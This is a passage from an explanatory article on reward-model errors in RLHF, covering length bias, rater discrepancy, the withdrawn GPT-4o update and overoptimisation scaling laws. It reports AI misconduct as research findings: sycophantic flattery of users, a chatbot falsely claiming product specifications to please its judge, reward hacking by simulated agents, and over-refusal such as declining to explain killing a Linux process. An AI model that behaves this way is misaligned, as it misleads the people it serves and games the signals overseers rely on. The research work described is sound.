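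The estimate of γ was probably good partly because the simulated features had symmetric normal distributions. Under a symmetric distribution, the squared term is uncorrelated with the features, so a straight-line fit tends not to attribute the curvature to them. Response lengths are often far from symmetric, with a few very long responses, so the curvature could distort γ as well. Analysts can add squares and other functions of the features to X, but they will then need more labels.

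### A length correction with no human labels

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct reward models without asking anyone for a rating. They write the reward as

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x),

where r* is the reward they want and b is the bias. To estimate b, they fit a smooth curve to the rewards of many responses as a function of length, and then subtract it. Suppose the average reward is 0.5 for responses of 100 words and 1.5 for responses of 300 words. If a long response leads a short one by 0.8, subtracting the difference of 1.0 leaves it 0.2 behind.

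Huang and colleagues applied the method to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one is known to be better. A version that first subtracts a fixed penalty for length raised the average score by 3.11 points. Both versions reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023. A similar correction for headers, lists and bold text raised scores by up to 1.86 points. Processing 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on a single processor.

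They also trained language models on preferences chosen using the corrected rewards. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose by about 9.5 points for one model and 7 for another, compared with the original rewards. Because this measure itself corrects for length, RewardBench is a more independent test.

In the terms used at Tomsk, Huang and colleagues estimate a discrepancy with no field measurements. They can do this because they assume that the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero, whatever their lengths. If longer responses really are better on average, the method subtracts that real difference along with the bias. Scoring more responses can't reveal the mistake, because the scores contain only the sum of r* and b.

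Another option is to retrain the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that marked the padded, vague or otherwise exaggerated response as the worse one. This reduced the reward model's rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Retraining doesn't produce a separate δ to inspect.

### Repairing a reward where training exploits it

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* learns its correction g from comparisons, and a neural network represents g, so nobody has to list the features in advance. The method, PBRR, repeats a cycle:

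1. Train an AI system on the current reward.
2. Ask for preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference system, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Fit g to all the preferences collected so far, and add it to the original proxy reward.

People's preferences don't fully determine g. Suppose the proxy gives behaviour A a score of 5 and behaviour B a score of 3, but people prefer B. Raising B by 3 and lowering A by 3 both put B ahead by 1, so they predict the same preference between A and B. But if a third behaviour C scores 4, only lowering A puts A below C. PBRR favours lowering the behaviour that lost the comparison, and it keeps g close to zero where the proxy already agrees with people. These two constraints act like a prior for the discrepancy, based on the expectation that proxies usually err by rewarding something too much. PBRR relaxes them as data accumulate.

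The experiments covered four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded average speed, and the vehicles learned to block a motorway entrance so that other vehicles could not slow them down. Averaged over three random seeds, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks within the number of preferences allowed. One alternative was a method by Cao and colleagues that also learns an additive correction, but uses the standard training rule and collects preferences on the behaviours where its predictions are least certain.

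PBRR's main advantage over a fixed correction is that its new labels come from behaviour that the current reward encourages. In the simple machine example, this would be like measuring at x = 6 as soon as somebody wanted to run the machine there. This protection doesn't always last when training against the final repaired reward continues for longer. With longer training, results held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

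All the preferences came from a program that knew the true reward and added random error. The experiments therefore had no rating discrepancy, and none of them involved a language model.

### Correcting averages instead of single scores

Some of the work that followed in 2026 has a more modest aim, which is to estimate an average human rating without trusting the judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that an AI judge rate every response and people rate a subsample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

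average judge rating of all responses + average of (human − judge) in the subsample.

If a judge gives 1,000 responses an average score of 4.1, and people rate a random 50 of them 0.4 lower on average, the corrected average is 3.7. This correction works even if the bias depends on unmeasured features or follows an arbitrary curve, because a random subsample has, on average, the same mixture of errors as the full set. Kim also shows how to use fewer human labels by having people rate more of the responses whose human ratings the judge predicts poorly.

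*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives practical rules for a closely related correction. It recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, and its software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. Developers must randomly choose which responses people rate, and they should tune the judge on separate data and apply the correction even when the judge seems to agree well with people.

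An average discrepancy isn't enough to fix a reward, since subtracting 0.4 from every score doesn't change the rankings. But developers could still use it as a warning by repeating the estimate during training with fresh random samples. A growing gap would show that the reward was rising faster than people's ratings, even if nobody knew why.

All these corrections inherit the flaws of whatever they use as the human answer. Maia Polo and colleagues note that Bridge can use any reference, including a consensus of several annotators, but with ordinary ratings it can at best reproduce h, not the target judgment q. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly points out that a judge's error rates, when measured against fallible labels, show only how often the judge agrees with the annotator. The paper derives a correction that works if the annotators' error rates are known and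 the judge's errors are independent of theirs given the true answer. The errors would not be independent if the judge and annotators shared a bias, such as the pull towards agreeing with the user that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found in parts of some preference datasets.

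## The withdrawn GPT-4o update: when ratings differ from the judgment wanted

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its ChatGPT service. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Yet users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. The case illustrates rating discrepancy, the gap between the judgment that raters give, h, and the judgment that the developer wants, q.

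### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included fresher data and changes to how memory is used. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its written guidelines for its models,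 the Model Spec, discourage it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the testers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI is well placed to know all of this, but it is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to cause the sycophancy. It believes that they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made it worse. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its two accounts reports retraining the model without the thumbs data, so we don't know how much of the change that data caused.

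### What a larger user test would have shown

A larger A/B test would probably have made the launch seem even more justified. Suppose 55% of users prefer the new version. A test with 1,000 users estimates that share with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and a test with 100,000 users reduces the standard error to 0.16 points. Both tests estimate h but provide no information about q.

The A/B tests also show that at least part of the problem was in the users' ratings themselves. A reward model can score a bad answer highly because it predicts those ratings badly, but the tests measured users' reactions directly, with no reward model in between, and users still approved. OpenAI published no figures for calculating how much of the problem came from the ratings.

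OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it noticed the problem after the release, which complicates this explanation. OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of feedback it was. A written complaint about flattery contains much more information than a thumbs-down, and people may judge a flattering model differently after several days. The company said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

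### How much do people reward agreement?

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, that differed only in their standing instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two versions were sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions. On ordinary knowledge questions, all four scored between 53% and 55%. But after a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the baseline, and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

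Naveed and Fain then asked 200 people to each talk with one of the four versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. The objective version scored an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. The objective version also scored significantly lower on satisfaction than each of the others. Training a model on these ratings would move it away from the version that best resisted pressure.

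But the accuracy figures come from a different task, so the participants weren't choosing false answers over true ones. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed with them.

Other experiments also found a preference for agreement. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

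By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people rated a chatbot instructed to be extra sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than the default one. Their experiment had 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks. The default chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Naveed and Fain's baseline was also fairly sycophantic, and their two more sycophantic versions scored no better. Perhaps approval rises with agreement only up to a point.

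Preference datasets used for training also vary in how much they favor agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* measures how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A correction for agreeableness, modeled on Bridge's correction for length, could therefore have the wrong sign if developers fitted it to one dataset and used it with another.

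### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person wants, so developers could not work out what raters want just by studying how they behave. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). The result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

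Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann give three simple explanations that always work:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what π does, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what π does, and always picks the worst available action.

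The algebra resembles that of the simple machine, where any value of β fitted the data if the discrepancy made up the difference.

Preferring the simplest explanation would favor these three over a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R). Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce π, and these three contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic explanation would also have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what somebody will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

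We can't even tell whether a person wants something or its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). Negating both the planner and the reward in the true explanation therefore gives a false one that fits equally well and is almost the same length.

The claim that realistic explanations are longer is supported by an argument but not a proof, because nobody has formally defined "realistic". Program length also depends on the programming language, and the results apply only to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This is a mild requirement, and the result about opposite goals depends on no other assumption.

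### A choice between two answers

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, sets out a similar problem for pairwise ratings. The log odds that raters choose answer A over answer B are

ℓ = η + βΔ.

Here Δ = q(A) − q(B) is how much better A is than B under the target judgment. The multiplier β ≥ 0 is how strongly raters respond to that difference, and η is how much they favour A for other reasons. In the Bradley–Terry model, β = 1 and η = 0.

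As an invented example, suppose that A flatters the user, B points out a mistake, and 73% of raters choose A. The log odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. All four of these explanations predict that result:

| Δ | β | η | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0 | A is better, and raters judge the difference correctly |
| +4 | 0.25 | 0 | A is much better, but raters notice only a quarter of the difference |
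| 0 | 1 | 1 | The answers are equally good, and raters like flattery |
| −2 | 0.5 | 2 | B is better, but the pull of flattery outweighs what raters notice |

A million more votes would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out any of the four explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's person who always picks the worse option would be a fifth explanation, with Δ = −1 and β = −1. Xing excludes it by requiring that β isn't negative.

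A nearly even split is ambiguous too. If 52% of raters choose A, the answers may be about equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry reward model gives the two answers similar scores in both cases.

Raters' uneven attention can distort a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and η has no effect. Raters barely notice A's advantages, so the log odds of preferring A to either B or C are 0.1. B's advantage over C is obvious, so the log odds of preferring B to C are 0.5. If each pair appears equally often, fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so the best answer ranks second.

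Xing also looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it, whereas sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. This result fits the theory, but it could also come from pooling votes from different people and prompts.

### When a nearly correct model of raters is enough

No model of human raters will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small mistake does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for rewards inferred from people's actions. It measures the mistake by the KL divergence between the assumed and true behaviour, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.

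The first theorem shows that in a task with continuous actions, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed human model is close to the true one. For any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible true human model within that limit for which the inferred reward's squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

They illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes which numbers are more rewarding, from low numbers when θ is near 0 to high numbers when it is near 1. If the person picks a number close to 1, a standard model infers a high θ. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the standard model predicts to pick a number from one tiny interval. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour. Yet if the number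 we observed lies inside it, we should infer that θ is below 0.001.

Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, and their second theorem excludes them. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't make that person switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

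expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures the strength of the concavity. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves the limit.

The experiments support the optimistic theorem. Hong and colleagues simulated several biases in navigation tasks and a moon-landing game, and small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The inferred reward improved as the assumed model came closer to how these people played.

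But Hong and colleagues assume that a correct human model would leave only one possible reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't take for granted. The bound also guarantees little when the bias is large. In the two-option example, Bradley–Terry estimates Δ as ℓ, so its error is η + (β − 1)Δ. If β is 1, a pull of η = 0.1 causes an error of only 0.1. In the last row of the table, the error is 2 + (−0.5)(−2) = 3, which is enough to reverse the preference.

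### Assumptions that restore identification

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree on these judgments, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind.

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour make several assumptions. One is that the goal is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player who is serving and presumably wants to win the game, so we can infer the player's beliefs. Another is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that a person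 eventually learns to act well, we can infer the person's favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the rest, whereas assuming Boltzmann rationality lets us estimate the whole reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the conclusions about the reward become faulty.

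Developers can also test raters on answers of known quality. To continue the two-option example, suppose a developer writes pairs of equally good answers, one of which flatters the user, and 88% of raters choose the flattering one. Then η is 2, so βΔ is 1 − 2 = −1. Since β can't be negative, B is the better answer. If 62% of raters choose the better answer in pairs without flattery where Δ is known to be 1, then β is 0.5 and Δ in the original example is −2.

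This calculation assumes that η and β are the same for the test pairs as for the original pair, which is doubtful because raters' attention is uneven. The developer's knowledge of the test pairs must also come from a source other than ordinary ratings, just as the two-anchor correction for panels of judges needs outside measurements.

### Expert, delayed and assisted judgments

A different kind of judgment can supply that outside information. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers' impressions came closest. They were few and vague, but they contained a hint of the problem that was missing from the users' ratings.

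Another option is to collect ratings after the judge has seen how the decision turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing both customer and judge. When the judge rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer needed. When the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, training increased both satisfaction and real benefit. Chatbots trained this way also did better on both measures in a study with human participants, although the training feedback came from the language model.

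Developers can also give raters more time, better information or help from an AI system. In Xing's model, this is useful if it increases β for the flaws that raters tend to miss. Response times may also help by indicating how large the difference between two options is. In a visual task where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, the average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Nobody yet knows whether response times are useful when raters judge long answers.

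None of these methods measures q directly. Any error common to immediate and delayed ratings cancels out of the gap between them, as with anchors that share a panel's errors, so the gap is the full rating discrepancy only if the delayed ratings are right. In the statistics of simulators, mogp-emulator's *The Best Input Approach* similarly warns that if one simulator is a more advanced version of another, analysts can't realistically treat the discrepancy of each as independent of the simulator. Quick and careful ratings from the same people probably have related errors for similar reasons.

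### Is there a single target judgment?

So far we have treated q as a definite number that is hard to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that such a number always exists. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion and often form preferences only when asked. People also interpret words differently, so one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

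Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking example is an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 44 cases in which someone had given identical content clearly different ratings. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them and had formed one on the spot in 14. They selected these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. In a second dataset, 16.7% of ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

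Averaging ratings doesn't necessarily remove the problem. The more consistent annotators in the second dataset rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, and excluding the inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So the choice of raters matters, but these results don't show which verdict is right. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly treats ratings as survey measurements that depend partly on the interface.

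Statisticians can reply in part that discrepancy is only a modelling device, even for physical simulators. mogp-emulator's *Why Model Discrepancy?* advises analysts to decide in advance which features of the difference they care about. Similarly, the best value of a tuning parameter is the one that performs best by a standard the analyst has chosen.

This reply works for the discrepancy but not entirely for the target. The fallout at Tomsk existed regardless of what anyone thought of the plume model, but a careful judgment of an answer may not exist until someone makes it. Developers therefore have to define q before they can estimate its distance from h. They could define it as the average verdict of people who know the subject, have an hour to check the facts and apply a written standard such as the Model Spec. They could then measure the rating discrepancy, though people could still object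 to the definition.

Developers may not need to settle on one definition of q. If three reasonable definitions put the flattering answer at −2, −1 and −0.3 relative to the candid one, and ordinary raters put it at +1, the ratings are too favourable to flattery under all three. The GPT-4o update was probably like this, since few reasonable standards would favour a chatbot that encourages anger and impulsive decisions. If two reasonable definitions instead gave −1 and +1.5, the disagreement would be about values, and better measurement wouldn't resolve it. The developer would have to choose a standard or let users choose. OpenAI took a step towards letting users choose in its first account of the update, where it noted that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of several default personalities.

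## Optimising against a reward model: experiments with an artificial rater

Any standard a developer chooses for judging answers is expensive to apply throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, whose score defined how good an answer was. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

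One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidate answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 candidates, an answer about a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

### Where the true reward peaks

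The curves depend on how far optimisation has moved the language model from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

KL = average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers y that the optimised model writes,

where π(y) is the probability that the optimised model writes y and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model would have written it. If every answer it writes is 20 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is ln 20, or about 3. For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues calculate it as ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score R well:

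best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α determines how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β determines how much the proxy's errors eventually reduce the benefit. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

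Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. As an invented example, let α = 1 and β = 0.25, and suppose the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| Candidates n | KL | d | Proxy score | True (gold) score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
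| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at 147 candidates, but this peak cannot be identified from the proxy column. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, this gives d = 2.72, where the true score is 1.36.

Values of d aren't comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence and found that best-of-n came close to it, while three common training methods fell well short.

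### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the true score peaked higher. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the true score substantially, whereas going over the same labels four times didn't improve it. The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

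Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In a simplified model where the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, they prove that

improvement in true reward ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the labels contain too little information for further optimisation to help. The developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

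They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best true reward followed √log M closely (R² = 0.992), although log M fitted almost as well (0.990). Returns diminish quickly either way, since √log M rises by only 40% when the data grow 500-fold.

### Why searching for high scores is different

Someone who uses an emulator to draw a map chooses the locations independently of the emulator's errors, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel. But optimising against a reward model selects answers for their high scores, which can come from overestimates, so the errors in the selected answers tend not to cancel.

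Suppose true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A random answer has an average error of zero. But the best-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55, of which 1.77 is quality and 1.77 is error. Gao and colleagues give the general formula:

expected quality = score × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)).

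This selection effect makes the proxy overstate the improvement, but it can't explain why the true score falls, because under this effect alone the winner's expected quality would rise, reaching 2.72 with 10,000 answers. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where its score is no longer a good guide to quality. The simple machine had the same problem at x = 6.

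Even modest errors in the proxy do serious damage when reinforcement learning uses a weak KL penalty. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ) and then rescales. An answer that the proxy overrates by 1 becomes e^(1/τ) times as likely, relative to correctly rated answers, as it would be under the true reward. That is a factor of 2.7 when τ = 1 and 148 when τ = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the resulting loss of true reward, and it contains this exponential.

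Someone who searches an emulator for the best design can correct for the emulator's errors by running the simulator on the design the search finds. The equivalent for reward models is to collect labels on the optimised answers and retrain. Retraining also helps because, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes, a reward model generally can't represent human preferences exactly, so the best fit depends on which answers people have rated. Assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with retraining between them, adds βd log k to the final true score. Going from four rounds to eight therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on repeated retraining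 that also found diminishing gains.

### The gold model defines the truth

In the riddle example, the proxy selected an answer about potholes from 30,000 candidates. Its gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". The pothole answer is therefore better by this experiment's definition, although most people would say that the sponge is right.

The gold score serves as both the rated judgment h and the target judgment q, so the rating discrepancy q − h is zero by construction. The curves show only how shared model error and training variation grow under optimisation. Gao and colleagues describe the absence of a gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work.

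Learned gold models are also imperfect copies of human raters. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) predicted 75.2% of held-out preference labels. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gives 60% to 75% as the usual maximum for reward models, and *DualEval* (2026) found that a public reward model matched the human choice in 57% of coding comparisons and 71% of mathematics comparisons. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people, which no reward model could predict. But a proxy may also share the gold model's errors, which would make it seem more accurate than if it were tested against human judgments.

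### Tests against other standards

The rise and fall also appears with other measures of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's comparisons. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

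Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used questions with known answers, so they didn't need a gold model. They used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from a small language model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

AI judges can have the same problem, and their accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reliably predict which will be best for training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using AI judges of various sizes to supply the preferences. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed more often with a gold model on human-written stories, but judges that gave only a verdict produced better-rated writing models in seven of eight comparisons.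 Within one judge's training run, an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writing model than a later version with 82.3%.

This ranking may depend on the gold model, which was also a verdict-only judge from the same family and matched readers' votes 79% of the time. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare the best stories from each approach, it chose those from models trained with verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a model trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line.

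None of these three experiments asked people to rate the optimised answers. Aouad and colleagues also leave human preferences to future work. Lambert and Calandra point to symptoms in released chatbots, such as excessive hedging and a Llama 2 model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. These examples are consistent with overoptimisation but don't show where quality peaked.

### Uncertainty penalties

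Another way to limit the damage is to lower an answer's score when the reward model may be wrong about it. Yu and colleagues use

r(x) − w·u(x),

where u(x) measures uncertainty and w is the weight of the penalty. To get u(x), they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its squared error tends to be larger for unusual ones. They trained this network only on answers to GSM8K problems and then tried it on three test sets. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates.

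| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better.

With an ensemble of reward models, developers can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are versions of one formula. Let p be a probability distribution for the reward of an answer. Imagine an adversary who may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, at a cost of τ times the KL divergence between Q and p. The lowest total the adversary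 can reach is

r̃ = −τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

As τ grows, r̃ approaches the average score, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the lowest. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the strength of the KL penalty in training so that they don't have to tune a separate weight, though they note that the two values could differ.

For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The average is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

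| τ | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

At τ = 0.2 the approximation is far below the lowest score any member gave. The variance estimate is also poor in small ensembles, typically off by about 71% with five members.

Responding to uncertainty with pessimism is a choice. Hahami and colleagues also use a standard Bayesian account of reinforcement learning to derive an optimistic formula, τ log E_p[exp(r/τ)], in which uncertainty raises the reward.

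Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, apply pessimism to the whole policy instead of to single answers. They maximise

w × (expected reward under the main reward model) + (1 − w) × (lowest expected reward under any model in a set of alternatives).

In long training runs, average accuracy was about 4% higher than with the standard method.

### Are errors larger where uncertainty is larger?

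These penalties can only work if the reward model's errors are large mainly where the measured uncertainty is large. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states the assumption explicitly. The method gives less weight to a reward when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value or when human annotators disagree about its reward. With σ_m and σ_h as the standard deviations of these two kinds of disagreement, Singha assumes that

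E|proxy reward − true reward| ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h),

where f increases with both. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple simulated environments. But the annotators were synthetic, so the experiments can't tell us whether real people disagree in the cases where they are wrong.

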